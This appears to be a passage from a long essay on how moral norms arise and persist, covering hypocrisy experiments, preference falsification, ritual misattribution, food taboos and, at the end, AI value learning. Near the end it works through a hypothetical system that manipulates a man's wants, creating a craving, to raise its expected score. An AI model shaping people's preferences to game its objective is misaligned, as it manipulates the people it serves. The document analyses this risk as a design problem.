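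In their model, people first decide whether to contribute to a common project. A contributor normally gives up γ, but gives up more during hardship, when contributing is no longer worthwhile for the group as a whole. Someone who shirks without a good reason passes for a person in hardship with probability ε. Being trusted in the next round is worth *b*. How much a person values the next round compared with this one is given by δ, a number between 0 and 1.

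Under a flexible norm, which excuses people who seem to be in hardship, a shirker loses trust only with probability 1 − ε. In normal times, people therefore contribute only if

δ(1 − ε)*b* ≥ γ.

Under a rigid norm, which accepts no excuses, people contribute if δ*b* ≥ γ. If γ is 0.5, *b* is 2 and ε is 0.4, people contribute under the rigid norm if their δ is at least 0.25, but under the flexible norm only if it is at least about 0.42. People whose δ is between those values shirk if the norm accepts excuses.

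Rigid rules also cause waste. In an example from Lie-Panis and colleagues, a person who contributes during hardship loses 2 and brings others only 0.75, yet under the rigid norm the most patient people contribute anyway to protect their reputations. The researchers therefore expect flexible rules among family and friends, and rigid ones among strangers and wherever trust is low. The model can show what strict rules are good for, but not whether communities adopted them for that reason. It would count against the model if strangers who can easily verify each other's excuses turned out to hold equally rigid rules.

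Suspicion of excuses also affects what people say in public. Someone who admits that they would sometimes lie can be judged more harshly than someone who condemns all lying and then lies, because listeners take the admission as a sign of weak commitment to honesty and expect more lies in future. Where this happens, the public standard will be more absolute than most people's private one.

### The coin-flip experiments

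The best-known evidence that people want to appear moral without making the sacrifices morality requires comes from the psychologist Daniel Batson. *In a very different voice* describes three small studies with a total of 80 female undergraduates. Each had to assign one task to herself and another to a second participant. One task was dull, and the other offered something pleasant, usually a chance to win a raffle in this line of research. In the first study, 16 of 20 took the better task, though only one said afterwards that this was moral. In the second, the researchers suggested flipping a coin. Ten of 20 did so, and nine of those ten took the better task. Ten flips of a fair coin would favour the people flipping it that strongly only about 1% of the time.

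Sie (2015), in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, reviews the experiments that followed. On a nine-point scale, people who flipped the coin and took the better task rated the morality of their choice 7.11 on average, compared with 3.56 for people who took it without flipping. Labelling the sides of the coin to prevent confusion about the result did not make the outcome fairer. The researchers also watched secretly to identify participants who flipped the coin and ignored the result. These participants rated themselves at 5.56, still above the 3.89 of those who never flipped. Batson uses the term *moral hypocrisy* for wanting to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifice that being moral requires. People may also want to appear moral to themselves, since these participants made their choices alone.

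Defever (2016), in *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy*, used Batson's materials in a larger experiment with 161 students and found the same pattern in a weaker form. Of the 81 who flipped the coin, about 70 per cent took the better task. If half of the 81 lost the flip and no winner gave the task away, about two in five losers cheated. The same calculation for Batson's ten coin-flippers gives four in five. When students rated the morality of their choice, losers who took the better task averaged 5.06, not far above the 4.32 of people who took it without flipping, while honest winners averaged 7.71. This is weaker evidence of self-deception than Batson's, because the high moral ratings came mainly from people who had won fairly.

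The effect of mirrors is even more doubtful. In one of Batson's experiments, people who flipped the coin in front of a mirror used it fairly, which he attributed to the mirror making them compare their conduct with their standards. Defever put some students in front of one mirror and surrounded others with thirteen. Of those who flipped, 68 per cent took the better task with no mirror, 73 per cent with one and 70 per cent with thirteen.

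Apparent hypocrisy may often be weakness of will. Someone might flip the coin intending to accept the result, lose, and find the dull task harder to face than expected. *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* calls this "overpowered integrity" and presents evidence of both this and hypocrisy. In one test, participants could have the experimenter flip the coin, which a hypocrite should refuse because it leaves no room to cheat. Sie reports that 80 per cent of those who wanted a coin flip chose the experimenter's. When the worse task involved uncomfortable electric shocks, that figure fell to 25 per cent, and half the participants gave themselves the better task without a flip. Many people apparently intend to be fair but give up when the worse task is unpleasant enough.

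Alternatively, people may flip the coin hoping to win honestly, and look for a justification only after they lose. They would then be neither planning to cheat nor firmly resolved to be fair. Counting who ends up with the better task cannot distinguish these motives.

Sie also questions whether taking the better task was wrong. People who get lucky do not usually feel obliged to share their luck with a stranger they will never meet. By telling participants that others considered an equal chance fairest, the researchers may have led them to endorse a principle they neither live by nor expect others to live by. If so, the experiments show that the word "moral" affects people strongly enough to make some of them deceive themselves about a rule they might reject on reflection. Sie cites evidence that people predict their own conduct better when researchers ask separately what they would do in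 an ideal world and what they would actually do. People asked only what the moral thing to do is may describe the ideal.

### How a public norm can outlive private support

People sometimes misrepresent their views because of social pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran calls *preference falsification*. When they do, nobody can tell how much support a norm has. Suppose ten villagers all privately want to drop a rule that keeps women from trading at the market. The first will say so whatever others do, the second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on. All ten end up speaking, and the rule collapses. Now suppose the second villager needs to hear two others first. Only one person speaks, and the rule appears to have nine supporters, although all ten villagers still want to drop it.

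Something similar seems to have happened in Saudi Arabia. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found that the vast majority of young married men privately supported women working outside the home but greatly underestimated how many others agreed. *Understanding Cultural Constraints to Female Labor Force* (2021) puts the share of supporters at 87 per cent. The men's views mattered because a woman needed the approval of a male guardian, typically her husband or father, to take a job. According to J-PAL's *The Effects of Misperceptions of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation*, fewer than 15 per cent of Saudi women were in the labour market in 2017.

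Bursztyn and colleagues told a random selection of the men how much support there really was. These men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Four months later, their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home.

This is strong evidence that mistaken beliefs about other people's opinions had held some men back. It is weaker evidence for the figure of 87 per cent, since some men may have given the researchers the answer they thought respectable. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a survey of male and female students in Riyadh that largely confirmed the underestimation, but found a markedly different pattern for questions about how women's work affects the family. People may therefore be mistaken about only some parts of the norm.

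People sometimes enforce a norm they privately oppose. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, argue that they do this to make their own compliance look sincere. Anyone might comply because of pressure, so a secret doubter has a reason to criticise offenders as well. In laboratory experiments, one of which used a wine tasting, people who had conformed under pressure then publicly criticised a lone dissenter.

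This seems to contradict Jordan and colleagues, who found that punishers were more trustworthy. The difference probably lies in who gains most from enforcing a norm. In Jordan's game, punishing costs money, and people already inclined to return money were also more willing to pay to punish. Criticising a dissenter requires little sacrifice, and people whose sincerity is under suspicion have the most reason to do it. Enforcement can therefore signal sincere support in one setting and private doubt in another.

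False enforcement does not always fool its audience. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, point to many accounts in which people suspected an enforcer of having something to hide, and they use experiments to work out when this suspicion arises. If suspicion were common enough, false enforcement would stop being useful. It should work best where enforcing a norm looks normal, as it would for a teacher or a priest.

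A norm that most people oppose can spread if they see only their neighbours. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005) simulates a population in which a few fanatics support a norm and the vast majority oppose it. The norm did not take over when everyone could observe everyone else. If people saw only their neighbours, though, it could take hold where those few neighbours all seemed to support it, and then spread. Adding more fanatics, or links between distant people, made the norm less likely to spread. Wider contact should therefore help to expose a norm that few people want, provided that people can see what others really do.

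### Expressed outrage online

Social media show people far more of what others say than of what they feel or do. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), William Brady and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. Users who received more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. Users also adjusted to the people around them, and the reaction to a particular post made less difference in politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common. Two experiments in which the researchers controlled the feedback support the view that approval causes people to express more outrage.

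Readers also misjudge how angry writers are. In a 2023 study, Brady and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when writing a recent post, and asked other people to judge that outrage from the post. The readers overestimated it, especially those who spent more time learning about politics on social media. In further experiments, such overestimates made whole groups seem angrier and more hostile than they were. The comparison relies on writers' own reports of their feelings, and some may have played down their anger afterwards.

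A written record also gives more weight to people who write more. Suppose 10 of the 100 people in a town are furious about a new rule and each post about it nine times a day, while the other 90 are mildly annoyed and each post once every ten days. On an average day the furious write 90 posts and the others write 9, so a tenth of the town writes 91 per cent of the posts. This happens even if nobody exaggerates, and if approval also encourages exaggeration, the posts will be an even poorer guide to what the town thinks.

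### When a display becomes a conviction

Changing one's mind can also look like hypocrisy. Levy (2021), in *Not So Hypocritical After All*, argues that people who reverse their principles to suit the prevailing mood have often really changed their beliefs. In his view, humans evolved to update their beliefs in response to social signals, often without noticing. De Smedt and De Cruz, in *Empirically Engaged Evolutionary Ethics*, explain his reasoning. People tend to adopt the beliefs of prestigious members of their own group, and they keep only a sketchy record of their own beliefs, so they have little to compare a new opinion with.

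Experimental evidence supports the claim that people can lose track of their own opinions. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked people for their views on political issues and then misled them about what they had answered. Some accepted the false answers, gave reasons for them, and later held views closer to those answers. If misleading people can change their views, a friendly audience probably can too. But Levy's account also makes hypocrisy difficult to detect, because sincere people whose beliefs follow social signals would, like hypocrites, change their opinion again when the audience changed.

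People who notice that their moral views have changed have a reason to hide it. Fradera (2018), in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance*, describes research by Tamar Kreps and colleagues in which people judged leaders who abandoned a moral position to be hypocritical and ineffective rather than brave. A leader who expects this reaction may keep defending the old position in public after privately giving it up.

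People can also come to believe views they first professed insincerely. Golman (2020), in *Acceptable Discourse*, models public opinion as a game in which voicing an unpopular view makes others think badly of the speaker's values. Several levels of conformity can be stable. If people then look for reasons to believe what is convenient to say, and hear mostly one side, their private opinions and even their beliefs about facts may change.

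Other people can also insist that a speaker live up to a display, as the mindshaping hypothesis predicts. A chief who boasts of his generosity to attract followers will find it hard to turn away a hungry family while those followers are watching. If he gives in often enough, the family and its neighbours will come to expect help, and his children may grow up believing that a chief owes it to them.

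## Norms that rest on mistakes about causes

Some mistakes about causes can create norms that a community would not otherwise have. Others do little harm. For example, a chief may start feeding the hungry to attract followers, and his children may adopt the norm but be mistaken about where it came from.

*Causal misattribution* takes three main forms. People may blame a misfortune on wrongdoing, as when a village thinks a broken taboo caused a drought. They may credit a success to the wrong habit, as when farmers copy a rich neighbour's prayers along with his way of manuring fields. Or they may mistake the cause of their own moral judgement, as when a man disgusted by a practice says he objects to it because it is dangerous.

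### How a useless rite can seem to work

Suppose 100 people in a village catch a fever, and 80 per cent of them will recover whatever they do. Ninety perform a healing rite, which has no effect, and ten do not. Of the 90, 72 recover, and so do 8 of the other ten. Villagers who count only recoveries see 72 after the rite and 8 without it, which looks like strong evidence that the rite works. To discover that it does nothing, they would have to compare 72 out of 90 with 8 out of 10, which requires remembering the 18 people who performed it and did not recover.

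Selective reporting makes the mistake harder to detect. If families talk about every recovery after the rite but only a third of the failures, the village hears of 72 recoveries and 6 failures, a success rate of 92 per cent. Even a villager who compares rates will conclude that the rite helps. The village may also decide that the rite failed some people because they were insincere or had wronged a neighbour. Failures then no longer count as evidence against the rite, and villagers blame people who are still ill for their own illness.

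Something like this seems to have happened with rainmaking in China. Hong (2022), in *The Evolution of Ineffective Technologies in Human Societies*, searched the official dynastic histories for prayers asking for rain or snow to start or stop. He found 146 attempts for the Qing dynasty, which lasted until 1912. Of these, 54 are recorded as successes, 2 as failures and 90 with no outcome. Many of those 90 may have failed, since success was something to boast about. The definition of success was also generous. About 42 per cent of the Qing successes came on the day of the ritual, but the slowest took 30 days. If rain a month later still counts as a success, people rarely have to record a failure.

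Chance would have produced some impressive records even if everyone had reported honestly. Suppose that it rains after 30 per cent of rituals, and that people try 100 useless methods ten times each. About ten of the methods will seem to work five times, about four will seem to work six times, and one will probably seem to work seven times. It is sensible for people to adopt the methods with the best records, but those records are due to luck. An official who tries one method after another until it rains is also likely to credit the last one. In the drought of 1078, the governor Zeng Gong tried five methods in 20 days.

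Some Chinese scholars understood the problem. The sixteenth-century statesman Zhang Juzheng imagined three geomancers judging whether a site was suitable for a tomb. One predicts good fortune, another predicts bad fortune, and the third predicts good fortune followed by bad. Whatever happens, one of them will be right, and people will talk about him.

Most people find it hard to judge what results luck alone can produce. Hong asked Yi people in southwest China about a diviner who correctly predicts the sex of 50 babies out of 100. More than a quarter rated the diviner's ability as high or very high. Fewer than 15 per cent thought someone guessing at random would get 50 right, and most expected a guesser to do much worse. People who underestimate luck in this way can overrate a diviner even after seeing all of the diviner's failures.

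Many anthropologists would object that such rituals express emotion or bring a community together, and are not really attempts to get results. The Confucian scholar Xunzi held a similar view in the third century BCE, writing that rain after a sacrifice meant no more than rain without one, and that educated people should value the rite as culture. Hong (2025), in *Divination*, replies that people who consult diviners mostly want accurate information.

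The rainmaking records support his view. The emperor Daizong told a Buddhist monk that he would get no credit for rain that took more than three days to arrive. Song dynasty officials investigated a local god's record of answering prayers before the state granted the god a title, and they sometimes named the witnesses they had interviewed. People who only wanted to express their feelings would not have needed deadlines or witnesses. Most of the participants seem to have wanted rain, though the rituals may also have brought communities together.

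### Misfortune blamed on wrongdoing

In China, many Confucians believed that Heaven sent disasters such as drought when rulers governed badly. The official history of the Sui dynasty contains instructions for responding to a drought, which include praying, improving criminal justice and reducing taxes. The reforms could not bring rain, but rain would eventually come and make them seem to have worked. A mistake about what causes rain could therefore have encouraged more humane government.

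The same reasoning can make people feel guilty about harmless acts. According to *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences*, some women in the Eastern Cape of South Africa blamed ringworm and weak immunity in young children on mothers who had eaten taboo foods such as fish, potatoes and peaches during pregnancy. Research has not established this link.

People who explain a misfortune by searching for an earlier offence will usually find one. Suppose 60 of 100 mothers ate a forbidden food while pregnant, the food had no effect on their children, and ten of the 100 children get ringworm. About six of those ten will have mothers who broke the taboo, so neighbours who question only those ten mothers will find an offence in most cases. The other mothers who broke the taboo, about 54 of them, have healthy children, so nobody asks what they ate.

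If the victims of a misfortune seem innocent, people may blame someone else. In *Magic, Explanations, and Evil*, Singh finds that people in nearly every documented society believe that malicious members of their own group cause some misfortunes by magic or supernatural powers. Some of these supposed offenders are sorcerers, who use learned spells. Others have the evil eye, which does harm through looks or words. Witches are the most frightening, because people believe that they have extraordinary powers, do abhorrent things and threaten everyone's survival.

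Singh attributes these beliefs to three processes: people keep ideas about magic that they find intuitive, plausible explanations of serious misfortunes, and stories that demonise someone they want to mistreat. The first two lead to honest mistakes, but in the third, some people have a motive to encourage the mistake, such as wanting a rival's land.

Singh's theory explains why people believe witches are moral monsters as well as causes of illness, when a simple explanation of illness would need only the cause. Similar beliefs occur around the world, but this does not establish the theory because other explanations could also predict it. A better test would be whether beliefs change when conditions change, and Singh offers ten predictions of this kind.

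Belief in harmful magic may also do some good. *Harmful Magic Helpful Governance*, a reply to Singh, points out that people who expect an offended neighbour to bewitch them have a reason not to give offence, and to settle any quarrels that do arise. It also argues that belief in witches encourages people to make sacrifices for the group, such as joining others to punish offenders. These benefits could be real, but they could still be outweighed by the harm to people accused of witchcraft and the suspicion that every illness may cause.

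### Is supernatural punishment an error, a threat or a help?

Belief in witches is one version of a wider idea that gods, ancestors or unseen forces respond to how people behave. Scholars disagree about why people so often believe that these powers punish wrongdoing. The belief may be a mistake people make when looking for the causes of misfortune, a threat some people use to control others, or an idea that spread because it helped groups cooperate.

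If belief in supernatural punishment is only a mistake about causes, almost anything people happened to do before a misfortune could be treated as an offence. Eating peaches fits this explanation well. The explanation accounts less clearly for why the offences so often include acts such as theft or disrespect for elders, which other people have reasons to discourage.

The belief that spirits punish offences is easier to explain if people use it as a threat. A farmer who cannot guard his yams all night would like his neighbours to believe that a spirit makes thieves ill. An elder may want young men to fear the spirits if they eat food that taboos reserve for him. Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki include deception among the ways people get others to behave as they want, and supernatural threats suit this purpose because they can deter believers even when nobody is watching. If this account is right,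 the offences that spirits are said to punish should mostly be ones that harm whoever spreads the belief, and they should change when different people gain power. The account would be weaker if people mainly warned of punishments for acts that nobody had an interest in preventing.

But a threat works only if people believe it. Hong makes this point about divination in ancient Greece, where commanders could use omens to encourage their soldiers only because many soldiers trusted omens. Someone who invents a vengeful spirit likewise depends on listeners who already find such spirits plausible, perhaps because they have seen a thief fall ill and mistakenly concluded that a spirit caused it. The person making the threat may believe it too, so it is hard to tell a manipulative elder from a sincere one.

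The third account relies on competition between groups. If people who fear the gods steal less from each other, their communities may prosper and grow, and the belief may spread with them even if nobody set out to benefit from it. If this account is right, the offences believed to bring punishment should be ones that harm the group as a whole, including offences by the powerful. One difficulty is that people who privately doubt the gods can be dishonest and still gain from everyone else's honesty. Another is that supernatural beliefs can also divide a community, as accusations of witchcraft do.

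Telling the second and third accounts apart requires knowing who gains from particular beliefs. A god who punishes commoners for eating the chief's fish fits the second account, while a god who sends a drought because the emperor taxes too heavily fits the third better. The emperor's critics also found that belief useful, though. A belief could start as a mistake, survive because elders found it useful and then help a group against its neighbours, so evidence for one of these processes does not rule out the others.

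### Copying without knowing what works

Henrich and McElreath, in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, point out that learners often cannot tell whether people are successful because of how they farm, cook or sacrifice to the spirits. Finding out would take a great deal of effort, so natural selection may have favoured a tendency to copy successful people in many respects at once, even though some of their habits are useless or harmful.

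Leaving out steps that look pointless can be dangerous. A step that removes a poison may look no more useful than a prayer to someone who does not know about the poison. Henrich and McElreath describe the explorer Robert Burke and his companions, who set out to cross Australia in 1860 and ran out of food in the desert. They had seen Aboriginal people making bread from nardoo, a fern, and began making it themselves, not knowing that nardoo is toxic and hard to digest unless it is properly processed. Burke and one companion died, poisoned and starving, although they had eaten what seemed to be enough.

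People can improve a technique without understanding it. Researchers in Lille, France, asked students to adjust four weights on the spokes of a wheel so that it would roll down a track as fast as possible. Each student had five attempts, and the next student saw the last two designs and their speeds. Across 14 chains of five students, the average speed of a student's final design rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first student to 146 for the last, close to the maximum of about 154. The researchers also showed students ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students in the chains got an average of 4.6 right and the last got 4.5, when guessing would have given 5.

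In another 14 chains, students also wrote a theory of how the wheel worked for the next person. Speeds rose at about the same rate. The theories were usually incomplete, and they narrowed what students tried. For example, students who inherited a theory about how close the weights should be to the axle mostly built balanced wheels. They learned more about the effect of that distance and less about the wheel's balance, which also mattered. An inherited explanation can therefore discourage people from making the observations that would correct it.

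People using the wheel could measure the result within seconds, which people following a moral norm can rarely do. The effects of a rule about marriage or inheritance may take decades to appear, and a community's fortunes also depend on its weather, its neighbours and its other rules. The experiment shows that people can improve something without understanding it, but moral norms will probably improve less reliably.

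It can also be hard to tell how blindly people copy a practice. The processing of cassava, a root that contains toxins, has become the standard example of people trusting tradition over their own judgement. *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* questions this example. If people process the root partly because it tastes better that way, they have their own reason to do it, even if they know nothing about the toxins.

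People who copy a successful society, like people who copy a successful neighbour, have trouble telling which practices caused the success. After Britain defeated China in the First Opium War, the Chinese ruling class attributed the defeat entirely to British ships and guns, and tried to acquire the same weapons. By 1919, leading reformers blamed traditional Chinese culture in general, and called for science, democracy, monogamy and an end to arranged marriages. Science clearly contributed to Western power, but it is much less clear that marriage customs did. Someone who opposed arranged marriages for the sake of the people in them would have had a good reason either way.

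### Taboos that protect people for reasons they may not know

The best-documented case of a useful taboo comes from three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji. In *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, Henrich and Henrich (2010) studied foods that women there avoid while pregnant or breastfeeding. Breaking a taboo is supposed to bring social or supernatural punishment. Large reef fish can contain ciguatera toxins, which build up along the food chain and can harm a fetus or pass to infants in breast milk. In a random sample of adults, 58 per cent had been poisoned by seafood at least once.

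More than 87 per cent of the women said that moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle, all of which can be toxic, were taboo during pregnancy. Far fewer said this of any safe food. Henrich and Henrich used interviews with 75 women about their past pregnancies to calculate that a woman's chance of fish poisoning was about 7 per cent a year when she was neither pregnant nor breastfeeding. It was 4.3 per cent during pregnancy and 2.7 per cent during breastfeeding.

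Almost every woman observes the main taboos, so there was no comparison group of women who didn't. Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that women may avoid poisoning at these times for other reasons. But women say they crave fish while breastfeeding, which should lead them to eat more of it. The close match between the taboos and the toxic species is probably stronger evidence, because that match would be a remarkable coincidence if the taboos had nothing to do with poisoning.

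Most of the women had learned the taboos from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law. Almost a quarter mentioned "wise women", whom people respect for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth, and fewer than 5 per cent mentioned learning anything from experience. If women in each generation learn from those whose families do well, protective taboos can become common without anyone understanding the toxin. The study found the pattern of learning that this explanation requires, but it did not observe the taboos evolving.

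The same way of learning also produced taboos on safe foods. A minority of women avoided freshwater eels, which are not toxic. Villagers think of them as similar to moray eels, so some women may have extended the moray taboo to them. These women agreed with the majority about other foods 87 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the rest, which suggests that they had received less consistent advice and had filled in the gaps themselves. About a fifth of the women said they avoided meat, and all of them meant pork.

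Elsewhere the stated reason for a taboo is false. *Socio-Ecological Factors That Influence Infant and Young Child Nutrition in Kiribati* quotes a senior health worker who said that pregnant women there avoid octopus, a source of protein, because people think it will make the baby bald. Octopus does not make babies bald, but to know whether women would be better off eating it, one would have to compare the health of mothers who eat it and mothers who don't, and of their children.

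The danger of relying on the stated reason is clearer in Madagascar. *Antenatal Food Avoidances in Madagascar Suggest an Evolutionary Link Between Subsistence Patterns* reports that people in fishing communities associate eating moray eel with witchcraft, and suggests that such taboos may still protect mothers and children from real harm. If the morays there are as toxic as those in Fiji, a pregnant woman who stopped believing in witches and started eating moray would put her baby at risk, even though she had corrected a false belief.

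The reverse mistake is to treat a norm's usefulness as evidence for the reason people give for it. Suppose women who avoid moray because they fear witches are poisoned half as often as women who eat it. This would be good evidence that they should keep avoiding it, but not that witches exist, since the toxin would produce the same result if there were no witches. Similarly, a tax cut meant to please Heaven and bring rain may relieve hungry farmers without affecting the weather.

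The age of a norm does not show that it is useful, either. Rainmaking lasted in China for more than two thousand years. A taboo may also help in one way and do harm in another. In the Komodo district of Indonesia, mothers keep fish from young children because they think it causes allergies or stomach upsets. *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children* found that 32 per cent of mothers there ate fish in the wet season while their child did not. Some of the children may avoid an upset stomach, but they also miss a nutritious food.

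A false reason for a norm can also keep people following it after it stops being useful. If the toxin disappeared from Fijian reefs, women who feared supernatural punishment would have no reason to give up the taboo, unlike women who knew why it had been useful, and might go without good food for generations.

### Reasons that did not produce the judgement

People can be as mistaken about the causes of their own moral judgements as about the causes of rain. Sesardic's explanation of the incest taboo relies on people misidentifying the cause of their aversion.

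People can give reasons for opinions they do not hold. Some of Strandberg and colleagues' participants defended political answers they had never given, without noticing that their answers had been switched. Psychologists call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. The participants' reasons cannot have led them to answers they never chose. This does not show that people also invent the reasons they give for their real opinions, since a person may have thought hard about one issue and hardly at all about another.

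Another sign that a reason is mistaken is that the judgement survives without it. Suppose a man hears about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, using reliable contraception, and are both glad they did. He says it was wrong because a child might be disabled. When reminded of the contraception, he says it must have hurt them. When reminded that it didn't, he says he can't explain it but it was still wrong. Psychologists call this *moral dumbfounding*. His answers suggest that his judgement came from somewhere else, perhaps disgust or a rule he learned as a child, and that he was looking for reasons to support it.

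But he may still have reasons. He may doubt that any contraception is so reliable, or that the couple will never regret what they did. He may then have stopped arguing only to be polite. He may think it wrong to take a serious risk even when nothing bad happens. Or he may regard the rule against incest as a sufficient reason in itself, just as someone might refuse to break a promise without being able to say whom it would hurt. To show that he is dumbfounded, a researcher would have to check that he believes the story and holds neither of these principles. If he condemns the couple because he doesn't believe they were unharmed, he is giving his real reason.

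Mistakes about the source of a feeling might help explain how an aversion becomes a rule for everyone, the moralization problem that Wolf raised. A man who knows that he dislikes oysters because of his own taste has no reason to stop others from eating them. But if he thinks that his disgust at incest is a response to something bad in the act itself, he may expect everyone to see it and blame those who don't. The norm would then seem to him an external demand rather than his own preference. This cannot be the whole explanation, though, because people do not condemn everything that disgusts them. Something else, such as the example of people who already condemn incest, must determine which feelings they treat as moral.

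We can test whether a reason supports a norm by seeing what happens when people stop believing the reason. In the drought of 1934, a Daoist master performed a rainmaking ritual in Shanghai and rain followed, but a leading newspaper still made fun of him. Of the 66 articles Hong found from that year that mentioned praying for rain, 44 per cent were clearly hostile, and nine in ten of those did not mention any failed ritual. Educated people's belief in rainmaking had depended on an old theory of what causes rain, and once they adopted a different theory, even a success could not persuade them. If someone's objection to incest depended in the same way on the danger to children, it should weaken once they were convinced that no child could result.

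## What a learning system can infer from human practice

Observers cannot tell why people follow a norm just by watching them, and the people themselves may be wrong about the reason. AI systems that learn about morality from people have the same problem, since their evidence is what people do, say, write, punish and approve of. Group competition, preference shaping, self-presentation and mistakes about causes have all influenced these practices.

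*Value learning* means having an AI system infer what people value from evidence of this kind, instead of having programmers write it down, because they would almost certainly leave something out. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) describes a hypothetical household robot that serves a family's cat for dinner because it has information about the nutritional value of meat but not about how the family feels about the cat.

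### Working backwards from choices

The best-known method of value learning is *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply a *reward function* that scores each action in each situation, and a system learns by trial and error to earn a high total. In chess, the score can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but it is much less clear what to reward in a robot that scrambles eggs.

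*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that the inverse method looks for a reward function that would account for people's behaviour. A computer tries a function, calculates what someone with those rewards would do, compares this with what people did, and adjusts the function until the two roughly match. In the largest published application Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

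A simpler method is *imitation*, in which a system learns what people do in each situation without inferring what they want. This limits the system when circumstances change. If it has learned only that a woman drives over a certain bridge every morning, it has no basis for choosing another route when the bridge closes. It could find her another fast road if it had also inferred that she cares more about speed than scenery.

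People do not always choose what is best for them, so most versions of the method allow for random error by assuming that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(*Q*/σ), where *Q* is the option's value to the person and σ measures how erratic their choices are. Suppose a hunter gives the best cut of meat to an elder nine times in ten. The formula then implies that giving it is worth about 2.2σ more to him than keeping it. The difference is 1.1 if σ is 0.5 and 4.4 if σ is 2. A careful man with a mild preference would therefore give away the best cut as often as an erratic man with a strong one.

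In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a moral trait. They had 300 people in the United States play a cooking game in which each player made onion soup beside a partner who had to walk further for onions. Players could pass onions to the partner, but this took time they could have spent on their own soup. In the first round, participants who identified as Latino shared 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and those who identified as White shared 0.14. The researchers inferred a reward function from each group's play and used each function to control an artificial agent. The function inferred from Latino participants' play gave more weight to sharing, and the agent it controlled also gave away more money in a different task.

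This shows that the method can detect a difference between groups and apply it in a new setting. It is weaker evidence that the agents had learned each group's values. The researchers themselves told the system to treat onions and money as the same kind of thing, and they did not check whether the Latino participants would really have donated more. People whose partner helped them in the second round also shared much more in the third, so the agents may have learned from the first round only how people treat a stranger before they know what to expect.

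### Predicting a value and acting on it

A system can predict what people value without acting on those values. A con artist may know very well what his neighbours would condemn, and use that knowledge to avoid getting caught. An anthropologist can describe a food taboo in detail and still eat the food at home. To *absorb* a value, a system has to come to act on it, even when it could gain by doing something else.

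An inferred reward function only describes a person, so somebody has to decide what the system should do with it. Adopting it is not always right. A robot that learns that an old man loves meat should probably help him get some, not start wanting meat itself. Sarma and Hay summarise a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that takes account of this. The machine's only purpose is to realise human values, but it starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from people's choices.

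Even a system built to satisfy people's wants could do harm by changing those wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the product. Uncertainty about what people want can make this kind of preference shaping look worthwhile.

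Suppose a system expects to score 10 by serving a man's present wants. It could instead give him a craving for a snack that is very easy to supply. If the craving counts as what he really wants, the system scores 100, and if it doesn't, the system still scores 9.5. Even if the system gives the first possibility a probability of only 1 per cent, it expects 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, so it creates the craving. Better predictions of what people will choose would not prevent this. The designers would have to make the system assign zero or very low probability to the idea that a want it has just created is the man's real one.

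### Conduct, speech, punishment and considered approval

Heyes divides behaviour related to norms into compliance, enforcement and commentary (what people say others ought to do). Some commentary is casual, and some expresses what people approve of after learning the facts and thinking about them. A learning system could use all of these as evidence, but each can mislead it.

People's conduct shows what they will give up. A man who shares his food in a famine gives better evidence that he values sharing than one who praises sharing when he has plenty. But people may also comply with a norm because they have no choice. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* points out that people often follow norms they do not endorse, or accept norms that work against their own needs without realising it. The article is about social robots, which would add to the followers of such norms if they copied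 this compliance.

How people behave also depends on who is asking and who else is watching. In the experiments in *Why people follow rules*, an experimenter stated the rule, so participants were partly responding to a demand. This isn't a flaw in a study of rule-following, since every rule is a demand. But related research suggests that people may follow rules less once they see what others do, so a system that observed only the first few days after a rule was introduced could easily overestimate how much people care about it.

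Speech covers much more than conduct can. People can judge a crime nobody has committed, and they can give reasons, though some of those reasons had no influence on their judgement. They also adjust what they say to their audience, and those who feel strongly write more than those who don't. A system that learned mainly from text would learn a good deal about the morality people profess, but would have to find out separately how far they live by it.

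Punishment helps distinguish norms from habits. Most people in a village may eat at noon, but if nobody minds when a neighbour eats at two, there is no norm. Punishment is weaker evidence of private conviction, because people who secretly doubt a norm may punish violators to look sincere. People may also learn how to punish by watching others. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* explores whether people can infer general rules of enforcement from how others react to some violations and apply them to new ones. If they can, a harsh punishment may reflect local custom about punishing more than anger at the offence.

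Where almost everyone obeys a norm, a learner sees little punishment. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could work out an arbitrary hidden rule in a simulated community where at least one other agent broke the rule in every test. Even so, the best model completed its task without a violation in only 55.3 per cent of tests, and the models learned little from seeing others punished.

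Considered approval can correct some of these distortions. A woman who has learned that peaches do not cause ringworm may stop condemning mothers who eat them. But what people approve of on reflection depends on the arguments they hear. Armstrong and Mindermann describe research in which people said which choice in a gambling puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing a case for the other answer. Even the order of questions can change how people describe their values. Because people could reach different considered views after different conversations, there may be no single view for a system to discover.

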